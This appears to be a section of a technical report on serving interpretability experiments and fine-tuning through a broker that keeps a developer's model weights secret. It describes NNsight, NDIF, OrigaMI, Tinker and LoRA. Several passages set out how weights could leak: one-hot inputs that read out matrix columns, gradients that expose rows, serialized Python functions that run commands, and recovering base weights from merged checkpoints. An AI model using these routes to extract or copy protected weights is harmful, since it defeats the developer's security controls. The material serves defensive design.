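Eighteen projects in the invented portfolio read activations, change them or obtain gradients. A sampling service can't support these projects, because the researcher's operations must happen while the model is running. Academic researchers already use a service that allows this. It hosts models whose weights are public, so it has no secrets to protect, but most of its design would carry over to a developer's own broker.

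### How NNsight and NDIF work

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a library and a service for running interpretability experiments on hosted models. NNsight, the library, is for researchers who use PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large models loaded on its servers and runs NNsight experiments on them. The team built both because interpretability research was falling behind advances in models. Of the papers they surveyed from February 2023 onwards, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The cost of running larger models may be part of the reason.

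A researcher who wants to look inside a model usually attaches hooks, functions that run whenever the computation reaches a certain point. Hooks normally run in the same process as the model, so the researcher's program has to load the weights. NNsight avoids this through deferred execution. The researcher writes PyTorch code as if the internal values already existed, for example to double the output of layer 40. NNsight records the operations instead of running them immediately. The record, which the paper calls an intervention graph, lists each operation and where its inputs come from. The researcher's computer needs only a skeleton of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but no weights. She can use the skeleton to catch many mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong size, before sending anything.

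The model's computation is also a graph, and two kinds of link connect it to the experiment. A getter passes a value from the model to an operation in the experiment, and a setter passes a value from the experiment to an operation in the model. The combined graph must not contain a loop. A researcher can therefore use layer 40 to change layer 50, but she can't use layer 50 to change layer 40 in the same run, because the model computes layer 40 first.

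### One activation-patching experiment

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one prompt into another and measures how much the answer changes. Suppose she wants to know where a model represents whether a statement is true. She computes the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false" for the prompts "Paris is in France. This statement is" and "Paris is in Japan. This statement is". In this invented example, the difference is +3 for France and −2 for Japan.

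Her code puts both prompts in one batch. It replaces layer 40's output at the word "Japan" with layer 40's output at the word "France", then marks the second prompt's new logit difference with a save command. When this block of code ends, NNsight converts the graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF with the prompts.

NDIF's front end passes the request to the processes that have already loaded the model. NDIF splits a large model over many GPUs, and each process holds a slice of the weights. A head process forwards the request, with the whole graph, to the others. They run the prompts together, pausing at layer 40 to make the replacement, and the remaining layers continue from the changed value. The server deletes each intermediate result once no later operation uses it. The head process then stores the saved number and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads it.

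Suppose the number is +2. The patch has closed (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)), or 80%, of the gap between the prompts. This suggests that the activation at the country's name carries most of the relevant information by layer 40, although she would need many more prompt pairs to be confident. To find where the information goes next, she repeats the patch at each of 100 layers for each of the five words or punctuation marks from the country's name onwards. The server runs 500 patches and returns one number for each, about 1 KB in total.

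### Performance tests and the eDIF pilot

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first compared NNsight with three other hook libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs. The task was activation patching on 32 sentences in which the model had to name the right person. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, NNsight took 0.335 seconds and the others took between 0.332 and 0.352 seconds. Recording the graph therefore added almost no time.

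They then ran the same kind of experiment on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, both locally and through NDIF. Local loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size, while NDIF already had the models loaded. Communicating with NDIF added a roughly constant delay to each patching run, but remote execution was faster for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

The last comparison was between NDIF and Petals, which spreads a model over many participants' computers. The two systems were about equally fast for ordinary inference over a network that carried about 60 MB per second. NDIF was much faster for patching, because Petals had to send activations to the researcher's computer to be changed and then receive them back, whereas NDIF changed them on the server and returned only the final measure.

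These tests provide little evidence about daily use by a group of researchers. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot of a European version, which ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. Sixteen researchers from seven countries had access to eight GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. The three main models had 124 million, 8 billion and 70.6 billion parameters. Requests peaked at over 700 in a day. Most succeeded, but the server sometimes froze or interrupted a run. Some models that spanned several GPUs crashed when an experiment accessed shared parameters.

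The researchers mainly used activation patching and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. About half of those who answered the survey estimated that the service saved them 10% to 30% of their time, and another third estimated 30% to 50%. Few participants answered, so these figures are weak evidence. The complaints are more useful to someone designing a broker. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes, and users wanted to combine several steps, such as selecting the largest activations and then training a probe, into a single operation on the server. The service also wasted memory because models couldn't share a GPU, so the smallest model, which needed less than 1 GB, occupied a 48 GB card.

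### Why the computation has to move to the model

The slow downloads in the pilot came with models far smaller than a frontier model. Suppose each layer of a large model produces 16,384 numbers per token, at two bytes each. For one million tokens, one layer's activations take up

1,000,000 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 32.8 GB.

If the model has 100 such layers, the total is 3.3 TB. At the 60 MB per second used in the Petals comparison, a researcher would need nine minutes to download one layer's activations and 15 hours to download those of all 100 layers. A million tokens is also a small dataset for some methods.

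A faster network solves only part of the problem, because activations must first travel from the GPU to the computer's main memory, and that link can fill up before the network does. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, tested a tool that exports activations in the background. When the server only processed prompts, which produces activations fastest, exporting even a small set of activations slowed the server by 12.9% to 31.6%.

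Large exports also undermine security. A limit on outgoing data that allows 3.3 TB of activations would also let a thief take a 2 TB checkpoint. If the server instead applies a probe and returns one number per token, a million tokens produce 2 MB. The developer can then set a limit that hardly affects the researcher but makes copying the weights very slow.

### What each method requires of the server

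The following sizes assume the same layer of width 16,384 and, where the amount of text matters, one million tokens.

| Method | What the server does | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Copies the layer's output | 32.8 GB |
| Steering | Adds a vector to the layer's output at every step | The generated text |
| Attribution by gradients | Runs the model forwards, then backwards | 2 MB, at one score per token |
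| Applying a probe | Multiplies each activation by a stored vector | 2 MB |
| Training a probe | Fits a vector to labelled activations | 33 KB |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | Trains a second network on the activations | 8.6 GB for 131,072 features |

Fast servers don't keep every value a researcher might want to read. The main gap is attention scores, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Modern servers compute them in small blocks and discard them without writing them to main GPU memory. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) replaces this process with one that keeps only the scores above a threshold. This increased the average time per token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recalculating the scores.

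Reading a model's internals can slightly change its output. Servers often merge neighbouring operations to save time, and a read point between them can prevent this, which changes the rounding. Yu and colleagues found that most read points left the output unchanged in the model they checked, but that reading two of the inputs to attention changed it when the model used a 16-bit number format. Evaluators who compare a model's internals with its normal behaviour should therefore check that their read points leave the output unchanged.

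To steer a model, the researcher uploads only one vector, about 33 KB, which the server adds at the chosen layer each time the model processes a token. The server must apply the vector to her request and to no others in the same batch. Many servers also save the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts with the same words. If one researcher steers the model and another doesn't, this reuse could carry the first researcher's change into the second's results. Blum and colleagues' prototype can't yet apply different interventions to requests that share a saved beginning.

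Gradient-based attribution needs a different kind of worker. To calculate gradients, the server runs the model forwards and then works backwards through the layers, so it has to keep values that an inference server normally deletes. For a 2,000-token prompt on a model with 100 layers, keeping one array per layer takes 6.6 GB, and a real calculation needs several per layer. NNsight supports gradients, but the operations in *OrigaMI* don't include them. A developer would probably run this work on a separate group of GPUs with software closer to a training system.

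Probes are the easiest method to serve. A simple probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, so the server can apply it by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Training a probe requires many labelled activations, but the server can do the training without sending them to the researcher, then return the 33 KB result. It should also report the probe's accuracy on examples not used for training, since the researcher can't inspect the activations herself.

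Sparse autoencoders need far more data. The researcher can store the activations on machines inside the protected environment, or train the autoencoder as the model produces them and then discard them. Storing them takes more space but lets her repeat the training with different settings without running the model on the text again. Users of the European pilot could do neither, because the service didn't support training these networks remotely. A trained autoencoder also slows the model and takes up GPU memory. Blum and colleagues found that using one at a single layer increased the time per token by 2.6% to 9.1%, and using five increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the five took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs.

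### Running user functions without stalling the batch

A shared server processes requests in batches, so the whole batch can be delayed when one researcher runs her own function partway through a layer. Suppose a server produces one token for each of 64 requests every 20 milliseconds, or 3,200 tokens per second. One researcher wants to change an activation with a function on her own computer, and sending the activation there and back takes 50 milliseconds. Each step then takes 70 milliseconds for all 64 requests, and the server's total output falls to about 914 tokens per second.

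Running the function on the server removes the network trip but not all of the delay. Fast servers record the sequence of GPU operations once and replay it, so the CPU doesn't have to start each operation. Ordinary hooks run on the CPU, which breaks this replay. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes an example for vLLM, a widely used inference server, that must turn replay off to use a hook. The example also reads the last row of the batch. With a single request, that row belongs to the prompt's last token, but on a shared server it might belong to another user's request.

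Developers can avoid the delay by offering a fixed list of operations. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 interpretability methods and found that three operations were enough to describe how all of them interact with a running model: read a value, write a value, or write a value if a condition holds. The researcher also specifies the layers and one of eight positions within them. For instance, the server can compare the activation at layer 12 with a given vector and, if they are similar enough, add a second vector at layers 15 to 23 to make the model refuse. The survey was small and looked at methods used during inference, but the list covers much of what the pilot's users did.

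Another option is to compile the experiment into the recorded sequence, so that its operations replay with the model's own. *OrigaMI* combines this with its fixed operations. In tests of nine methods on four models with up to 123 billion parameters, it reduced tokens per second by an average of 1.84%. Steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the time per token by 1.2% with OrigaMI, 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, another popular library. These results are consistent with the NNsight paper, which compared NNsight with other hook libraries, not with an optimised server.

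Compilation makes new experiments slower to start. Without special support, adding an operation requires restarting the server, which took 28 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds for larger models, such as one with 32 billion parameters. *OrigaMI* can switch operations on and off within microseconds, but only if someone installed them beforehand. It therefore suits methods that many people use repeatedly and is less convenient for a researcher who tries a new function every ten minutes.

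For new functions, the developer can run the researcher's code in a sandbox, a separate process that receives activations but can't reach the weights. This works well for reading activations, because the model doesn't have to wait for the code. DMI-Lib, a tool that Yu and colleagues tested, copies activations to a buffer on the GPU, lets the model continue and empties the buffer in the background. With seven read points in every layer, it slowed inference by 0.4% to 6.8% on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary PyTorch hooks slowed the same work by 34.0% to 59.8%, and NNsight by 54.1% to 71.2%.

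If the buffer fills up, DMI-Lib can either slow the model down or stop recording some requests. A developer with a busy server might prefer to lose some recordings, but one version of that setting drops the newest requests from the recording first, which could bias an experiment. Researchers need to know how many requests are missing, and most would probably choose to slow the model down instead.

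A sandbox is less suitable for changing activations, because the model can't continue until the code returns. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers run arbitrary code in hooks and gives each user a separate copy of the model. A slow function therefore delays only the researcher who wrote it. But with a 2 TB model, each researcher would need at least 25 GPUs, and code running in the model's process can read the weights.

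Several other tools from 2026 add activation access to fast servers. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM that can read and change internal values. Yu and colleagues found that when it exported every layer, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second, because the model had to stop for every copy. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a system that records activations and steers several layers while a model runs across multiple GPUs. According to *vllm lens*, a post about another vLLM tool, that tool ran 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single GPU and supports all four common ways of splitting a model, but is less flexible than NNsight.

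Each of these speed comparisons comes from the developers of one of the tools compared, and NNsight has changed since some of them were published. The *vllm lens* post predicted that a planned version of NNsight would close the gap, and NNsight's current page lists support for vLLM. A model developer should repeat the comparison on its own model before choosing a tool, especially since most of the published tests used models far smaller than a frontier model.

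### What would have to change for secret weights

NDIF lets users work with a copy of a model's parameters, so one user's edits don't affect another's results. This is sensible for public weights, but a copy of secret weights is as dangerous as the original, so a developer's broker must refuse any operation that returns a parameter. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could run a system like theirs and still keep their weights secret, but their performance tests all used open models.

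A server that checks only what a researcher saves can still leak weights, because she could add zero to a weight matrix and save the result, or write the matrix into an activation and save that. It is safer to forbid any operation she submits from taking a parameter as an input. This rule is easy to enforce with the intervention graph, because the server can inspect the inputs of every operation before it runs anything.

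Some permitted operations can reveal weights when a researcher combines them. The NNsight paper's first code example sets three numbers at the input of a weight matrix. If a researcher sets one input to 1 and all others to 0, the output is one column of the matrix. Repeating this for each input gives her the whole matrix. Gradients can also reveal weights, because the gradient of one output of a matrix with respect to its inputs is a row of that matrix. The logit lens can too, if researchers can apply the model's final matrix to any vector.

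The broker can close these direct routes by allowing reads and writes only between whole layers. For the logit lens, it can accept only activations that the model produced and return a few of the most likely tokens. It can return a fixed attribution score instead of a gradient. Ordinary activations also reveal something about the weights, so the broker needs to limit how much it returns.

The format of a request also affects how safely the server can run it. If the request is a graph in JSON, the server can reject any operation that is not on its list. If it contains a Python function, just unpacking the function may let the sender run commands in the process that holds the weights. The vLLM example in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* has to enable a setting named "allow insecure serialization" before it can install its hook. The 2024 paper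 on nnsight describes a graph of recorded operations, but the library's current page describes experiments as ordinary Python that runs during the model's computation. A developer who adopts the library should therefore check what the server receives and executes rather than rely on the paper's description.

NDIF also leaves some access control to Hugging Face, where users download the model's skeleton and model providers decide who may have it. A developer would use its own job credentials instead. The skeleton may be confidential because it shows how the model is built, so the broker could replace it with a list of numbered layers and their widths. Users' experiments must also be kept separate from each other. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype doesn't strictly isolate the memory of different experiments or verify custom GPU code, and say a production system would need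 to do both.

With these changes, the patching experiment would take two requests. In the first, the researcher asks the broker to run the France prompt and store the output of layer 40 at the country's name. The broker keeps the activation and returns only a reference to it, such as "activation 17". In the second request, she asks it to run the Japan prompt, replace the corresponding activation with activation 17, and return the difference between the logits of "true" and "false". She gets the same +2 as before, and neither the activation nor any weight leaves the broker.

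She can do this only because someone anticipated that researchers would want to store and replace activations. When a project needs an operation that the broker lacks, the security team has to review the new code and how it combines with the operations already on the list. Meanwhile, the researcher can prototype on an open model through NNsight. If the review takes months, she is likely to ask for the weights instead, so the developer needs engineers whose job includes adding operations for researchers.

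## Running fine-tuning and reinforcement learning through a training service

A developer that offers fine-tuning through a broker has to decide how much of the training procedure researchers control. The simplest service accepts a file of examples, trains the model with the provider's algorithm and makes the new version available. OpenAI's training APIs worked this way when Redwood Research described them in October 2025. This kind of service is enough for researchers who want to use the provider's algorithm, but those who study training need to change the algorithm.

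Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched the same month, instead exposes the individual steps of training. According to the documentation's overview page, *Tinker*, the researcher writes a training loop that runs on a computer without GPUs, and the service does the heavy computation. Tinker hosts models with public weights, but a developer could offer the same interface for models whose weights are secret.

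### Tinker's interface and how it has changed

The researcher first creates an adapter, a small set of extra weights that she can train while the base model stays fixed. Her loop then combines four operations:

- `forward_backward` runs a batch of examples through the model and scores the result with a loss function, a formula whose value training should reduce. It then works backwards to find the gradient for each adapter weight.
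- `optim_step` uses the gradients to change the adapter.
- `sample` generates text from the model with its adapter.
- `save_state` stores the adapter on the service.

Because the first two are separate, she can add up gradients from several batches before she changes anything.

These operations are still the core of Tinker a year later. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the current reference page, documents a second optimiser, Dimuon, alongside the original Adam, and an option to run some custom loss functions on the server. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the service began with 14 text-only models and has since added more than 20, the largest with a trillion parameters. Tinker also now has access controls for each project and an audit log, both of which a broker needs. Thinking Machines' launch documentation listed full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's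 weights, as an expected feature, but Tinker still trains only adapters.

Thinking Machines says it wanted to offer everyone the "same post-training API frontier labs use internally", but it doesn't name the labs. Even if the claim is true, Shlegeris may be right that most researchers who fine-tune models at these labs can read the weights, because the same API calls can run in a process that has loaded the checkpoint.

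A developer can use Tinker's design without renting Tinker. AgentScope's *TuFT* is an open-source server that works with Tinker's client software, and Twinkle's *Tinker Client* documents another compatible server. Researchers could point scripts written for Tinker at an internal server with few other changes.

Someone with training access can misuse it in ways that are hard to detect, so the broker should require a separate permission for training.

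### A supervised loop

Suppose the researcher has 6,400 questions that contain false statements, each with an answer that corrects the mistake. She wants the model to imitate those answers.

| Step | Where it runs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create an adapter | Beside the weights | The service attaches a new adapter to the model she names |
| 2. Prepare a batch | Researcher's machine | Her script converts 64 examples to tokens and marks which ones belong to the answers |
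| 3. Run `forward_backward` | Beside the weights | The service calculates the loss and gradients, and returns the loss and the log-probability of each token |
| 4. Run `optim_step` | Beside the weights | The service updates the adapter |
| 5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 | Both | The loop processes all 100 batches |
| 6. Save and sample | Beside the weights | The trained model answers new questions |
| 7. Grade the answers | Researcher's machine | Her script counts how many correct the mistake |

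For this loop she chooses the cross-entropy loss. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* defines it as

L = −Σ wₜ log p(xₜ),

where p(xₜ) is the probability that the model gives to token t of the example. The weight wₜ is 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for tokens in the question, so the model learns to answer such questions and not to ask them. If an answer has two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. If training raises the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss falls to 1.43.

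### A reinforcement learning loop

If the researcher has no example answers for the model to imitate but can grade what it writes, she can use reinforcement learning.

| Step | Where it runs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the adapter for sampling | Beside the weights | The service prepares the current version to generate text |
| 2. Sample answers | Beside the weights | The model answers each of 64 questions eight times, and the service returns the tokens and their log-probabilities |
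| 3. Grade the answers | Researcher's machine | Her script gives 1 point if the answer corrects the mistake and 0 if it doesn't |
| 4. Calculate advantages | Researcher's machine | Her script subtracts the average score for that question from each score |
| 5. Run `forward_backward` | Beside the weights | The service calculates the gradients from the tokens, log-probabilities and advantages |
| 6. Run `optim_step` | Beside the weights | The service updates the adapter |
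| 7. Repeat from step 1 | Both | The updated model answers the next questions |

If two of the eight answers to a question are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers then have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

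The basic loss for this loop is

L = −Σ (pₜ / qₜ) Aₜ,

where Aₜ is the advantage, qₜ is the probability that the sampler gave the token when it wrote the answer, and pₜ is the probability that the training worker gives it now. The two can differ because the adapter has changed in the meantime, or because the two workers round numbers differently. Dividing by qₜ corrects for this. If a token in a right answer had a probability of 0.20 and now has 0.22, the ratio is 1.1, and the token counts 10% more. Tinker also offers PPO, a more cautious loss that stops encouraging a change once it has moved the ratio by more than a set limit, which *Loss Functions* gives as 20%.

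Long tasks delay this loop, because a few slow attempts can hold up the next update. The current version of Tinker therefore offers "inflight" sampling, in which an attempt already under way can switch to newer weights as they become available. One answer may then come from several versions of the adapter. That is acceptable in training, but evaluations should sample from a fixed snapshot.

### New loss functions without new code on the server

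Researchers who study training often invent their own loss functions, such as one that compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. If the server ran these functions, it would be running unreviewed code next to the weights. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes a way to avoid this by dividing the calculation in two.

The server first runs the model and returns the log-probability ℓᵢ of each token the researcher is interested in. Her own machine calculates the loss from these numbers, along with its slope gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ, which shows how the loss changes with each log-probability. It sends back only the slopes. The server then runs `forward_backward` with the simpler loss Σ gᵢℓᵢ, treating the slopes as constants. By the chain rule, the gradient of the original loss with respect to an adapter weight θ is

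∂L/∂θ = Σ gᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂θ),

and the simpler loss has exactly the same gradient. Suppose the researcher's loss is ℓ² and the model returns ℓ = −2. The slope of ℓ² at that point is −4, so the server uses −4ℓ, whose slope is also −4.

This method requires an extra run of the model. Thinking Machines says it takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss and up to three times as long. The newer server-run losses need only one pass. To keep its weights secret, a developer would have to restrict what such a loss can contain, as it would for a researcher's function in an interpretability experiment.

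The method works only for losses that depend on the log-probabilities of particular tokens. A researcher could train the model to choose among four answer letters, but couldn't penalise it whenever a probe at layer 40 detects deception, because the probe needs activations. Training the model to match another model's probabilities for every possible token would be impractical, since the researcher's machine would need perhaps 100,000 numbers for each position in the text. A developer could add losses that use a stored probe or a second hosted model, but would have to review each one. New optimisers also have to run on the server, so researchers who design them must either rely on the service's engineers to add them or work with weaker models.

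### LoRA and the shared base model

Tinker's adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each weight matrix W of the base model unchanged and adds a correction, W' = W + BA, usually with a scaling factor:

W' = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has n rows and n columns, B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r is the rank. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives Tinker's default rank as 32. At that rank, A and B have 262,144 numbers each for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, so training adjusts 524,288 numbers, or 0.78% as many as the 67.1 million in W.

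The product BA has as many entries as W, but they can't vary independently because BA is a sum of r simple matrices. Each of these responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds one direction to its output. Full fine-tuning of W could change 8,192 such directions. Before training, A is random and B is all zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. The constant α scales the correction, and dividing it by r keeps the best learning rate (the size of each training step) roughly the same at every rank.

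The server never has to build W'. For an input x, it can calculate

W'x = Wx + (α/r)B(Ax).

The first term uses only the base model, so the GPU can read W once and apply it to tokens from many researchers. It then adds each researcher's small correction. With full fine-tuning, each researcher would have a different W, and the server would have to hold and read each one separately.

If the 0.78% ratio held throughout a model with a trillion parameters, each adapter would take up about 16 GB at two bytes per number. Twenty researchers could then share the 2 TB base model and add only about 310 GB of adapters, while 20 fully fine-tuned copies would take up 40 TB.

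Training a model takes more memory than storing it. Besides each two-byte trainable weight, a typical setup stores a gradient and two running averages for the optimiser, at four bytes each. That comes to 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB for the whole model, which needs 175 GPUs with 80 GB each. Training one adapter needs about 110 GB on top of the base model, so 27 GPUs would be enough, not counting the memory for activations. These figures agree with Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by John Schulman and colleagues, which says that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as sampling.

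LoRA also needs less arithmetic. For each input, full fine-tuning performs about n² multiplications to apply the matrix W, n² to pass gradients back to earlier layers and n² to calculate the gradient of W. LoRA replaces the last n² with a much smaller calculation for A and B, for a total of 2n² + 6nr. With n = 8,192 and r = 32, this is 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning.

### When adapters match full fine-tuning

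These savings matter only if adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with adapter ranks from 1 to 512. Schulman and colleagues tried a range of learning rates in every condition, since a poorly chosen rate could make either method look worse than it is.

The supervised learning experiments used two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, and tracked the loss during a single pass through the data. High-rank adapters followed nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first but fell behind later, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. An adapter seems to learn normally until it reaches its capacity.

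The *LoRA Primer* gives a rough rule that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as the training data has answer tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, each unit of rank adds about 2.7 million parameters. Rank 32 should therefore be enough for about 88 million tokens, or 88,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each.

Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, found a similar limit when it trained models to write clinical notes. Rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, but ranks 1 and 4 fell behind with 30,000. The examples had about 1,000 output tokens each, or 30 million in total. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the rule would suggest rank 11 where rank 8 was enough, so the rule may be slightly too cautious.

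An earlier paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), was less favourable to LoRA. In its experiments on programming and mathematics, models trained with LoRA usually learned less of the new subject than fully fine-tuned models, although the gap varied with the subject and the amount of training. They also forgot less of what they already knew. Schulman and colleagues accept that adapters do worse when the dataset is very large, as in pretraining, but argue that most training after pretraining uses much less data.

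Their results for reinforcement learning were more surprising. On two sets of mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise. They attribute this to how little information the training provides. The model can learn only about one bit from an attempt scored as right or wrong. In one experiment it made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gives about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Larger runs with Qwen3-8B on harder problems also showed almost identical progress at different ranks and with full fine-tuning.

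The argument applies to algorithms that learn from one score per attempt. Schulman and colleagues note that other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more information. All their reinforcement learning experiments used mathematics problems, so they are weaker evidence about agents that use tools for hours.

Schulman and colleagues also found several ways a researcher can get poor results from LoRA by mistake. Its best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a researcher who reuses the full fine-tuning rate may wrongly conclude that adapters don't work. Adapters should cover all layers, especially the large feed-forward matrices that hold most of the weights. Adapting only the attention matrices worked worse than adapting only the feed-forward matrices, even with adapters of about the same size. In some tests, increasing the batch size also hurt LoRA more than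 full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this may seldom matter.

Thinking Machines sells a service that offers only LoRA, so independent checks of its LoRA study are important. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository, repeated parts of the study on Qwen3-4B. It confirmed that adapters match full fine-tuning on small datasets, in both supervised and reinforcement learning, and that they need about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. In its supervised tests, however, lower ranks worked best with lower learning rates, so a researcher who changes the rank should recheck the learning rate.

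Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen3.5-9B, using three synthetic tasks that a program can grade. If an adapter does badly, it recommends trying other learning rates and a higher rank before giving up on LoRA. Fireworks AI and Baseten also sell model services, so a developer should repeat the comparison on a larger model of its own, as with the interpretability tools.

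The two methods can produce different models even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the trained weight matrices in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* and found that the two methods leave them with very different structures. This matters for research on how training changes a model's personality. If the developer fully fine-tunes its released models, an adapter might pick up the same skill with different side effects. Researchers on such projects should confirm their main results with at least one full fine-tuning run.

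### Whether sharing saves more than the service costs

Shlegeris left open whether a training service would be more or less efficient than scripts that load the weights. This depends mainly on how well an experiment fits the service's schedule and how much of a GPU cluster the experiment could keep busy by itself.

Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains that a group of machines trains many users' adapters together in repeated cycles. An older page, Thinking Machines' *Async and Futures*, puts each cycle at about 10 seconds. A 50-millisecond network trip is only 0.5% of that, but it can make a request miss the next cycle. If a script waits for the gradients before requesting the update, the reply arrives just after the following cycle has started, so the update waits for the one after that. Each training step then takes three cycles instead of one, and 1,000 steps take 8.3 hours instead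 of 2.8. The researcher can avoid this by sending both requests at once and preparing the next batch while the service works.

Even a well-written script may run more slowly on a training service than on dedicated machines, because a small batch takes as long as a large one. Thinking Machines says it designed Tinker for high total output rather than quick replies. A researcher who tries a new idea every few minutes will notice the delay more than one who leaves an experiment running overnight.

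Sharing one copy of the model saves the most when separate experiments would leave GPUs idle. They often would, because small batches don't fill a large machine, and the GPUs in a reinforcement learning run may be idle while a script grades the answers. Suppose 24 of the 27 fine-tuning projects in the invented portfolio can use adapters. If each project had its own copy of the trillion-parameter model, they would need 27 GPUs each, or 648 in total. With one shared copy, 58 GPUs have enough memory for all 24 adapters and their optimiser data, but they would finish the work at a reasonable speed only if most projects were idle much of the time. If all 24 are busy, the developer needs more GPUs and the saving shrinks.

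The other three projects need full fine-tuning. The interface can support it. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a similar service that lets users create either LoRA or full-weight sessions. But each of these projects changes the whole model, so each needs its own copy. At 175 GPUs per copy, running all three at the same time would take 525 GPUs. The broker still keeps the weights away from the researchers, but it no longer saves computation by combining their work. The developer could have the projects take turns, or ask the researchers to start with adapters and use full fine-tuning only for the final runs.

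A very large run gains little from sharing a cluster, because it can fill one by itself. The limits on how researchers can optimise their code matter more for such runs. Shlegeris expects these limits to matter more as AI systems take over more AI research, because researchers would then put more work into making computation efficient. He still thinks Tinker is flexible enough that researchers would choose it even if they could load the weights, and points out that they already like central services for inference. A developer can test this by running a few typical experiments both through the service and with the weights loaded directly, then comparing the GPU-hours used and how long each researcher had to wait.

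## Storing and releasing the weights that fine-tuning produces

Each fine-tuning run leaves new weights on the service, and the developer must decide where to store them and whether to let anyone download them. Both decisions depend mostly on whether the new weights work without the base model.

| Product | What it contains | Runs without the base? | What it reveals about the base |
|---|---|---|---|
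| Adapter alone | The small matrices A and B for each adapted layer | No | The number and width of the adapted layers, and traces of how the base responded to the training data |
| Merged checkpoint | The base with the adapter added in | Yes | Nearly everything |
| Fully fine-tuned model | A new value for every weight | Yes | Most of its abilities, and roughly what its weights were |
| Optimiser state | Running averages of recent gradients | No | Which weights the training was changing, and how strongly |

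Tinker saves some of these products separately. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes one command that saves everything needed to resume training, including the optimiser's averages, another that saves only the weights needed for sampling, and a third that prepares weights for download. The averages add about 62 GB to the 16 GB adapter on a trillion-parameter model, and 8 TB to a fully fine-tuned model. Some training systems also store a more precise copy of the trained weights with the averages. After full fine-tuning, that copy is the whole model, so the security team should check what an optimiser file contains before treating it as harmless.

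An adapter can also leak its training data. The Amazon Web Services page *Encryption of custom models* warns that fine-tuned models can repeat some of the data customers trained them on. An adapter therefore needs at least as much protection as that data, even if the base model is public.

### Why a merged checkpoint needs the same protection as its base

Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* gives the formula for merging, which is the LoRA correction applied permanently:

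W_merged = W + (α/r)BA.

Thinking Machines' tool normally processes the model one file at a time, so it needs only enough memory for about one file. Anyone who can read the base model and an adapter can therefore combine them into a standalone model without a GPU cluster.

The process also works in reverse. Someone who has the merged checkpoint and the adapter can calculate

W = W_merged − (α/r)BA,

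which recovers the base weights, apart from rounding. The merged checkpoint by itself already gives away nearly as much. If A maps an input x to zero, the correction disappears and W_merged x = Wx. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and an adapter of rank 32, such inputs fill at least 8,160 of the 8,192 dimensions. The two matrices behave identically on 99.6% of the input space, and any layer without an adapter is an exact copy.

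The small remainder could matter if the adapter taught the model to refuse harmful requests. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that an attacker with several merged models from the same base can remove an adapter's correction without having the adapter. The method averages the models to get a first guess at the base, then improves the guess by repeatedly estimating each model's low-rank correction and subtracting it. It used five models to recover an image classifier and the image generator Stable Diffusion, and eight or twelve for the language model Mistral-7B, depending on the type of fine-tuning. Recovering Mistral took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs.

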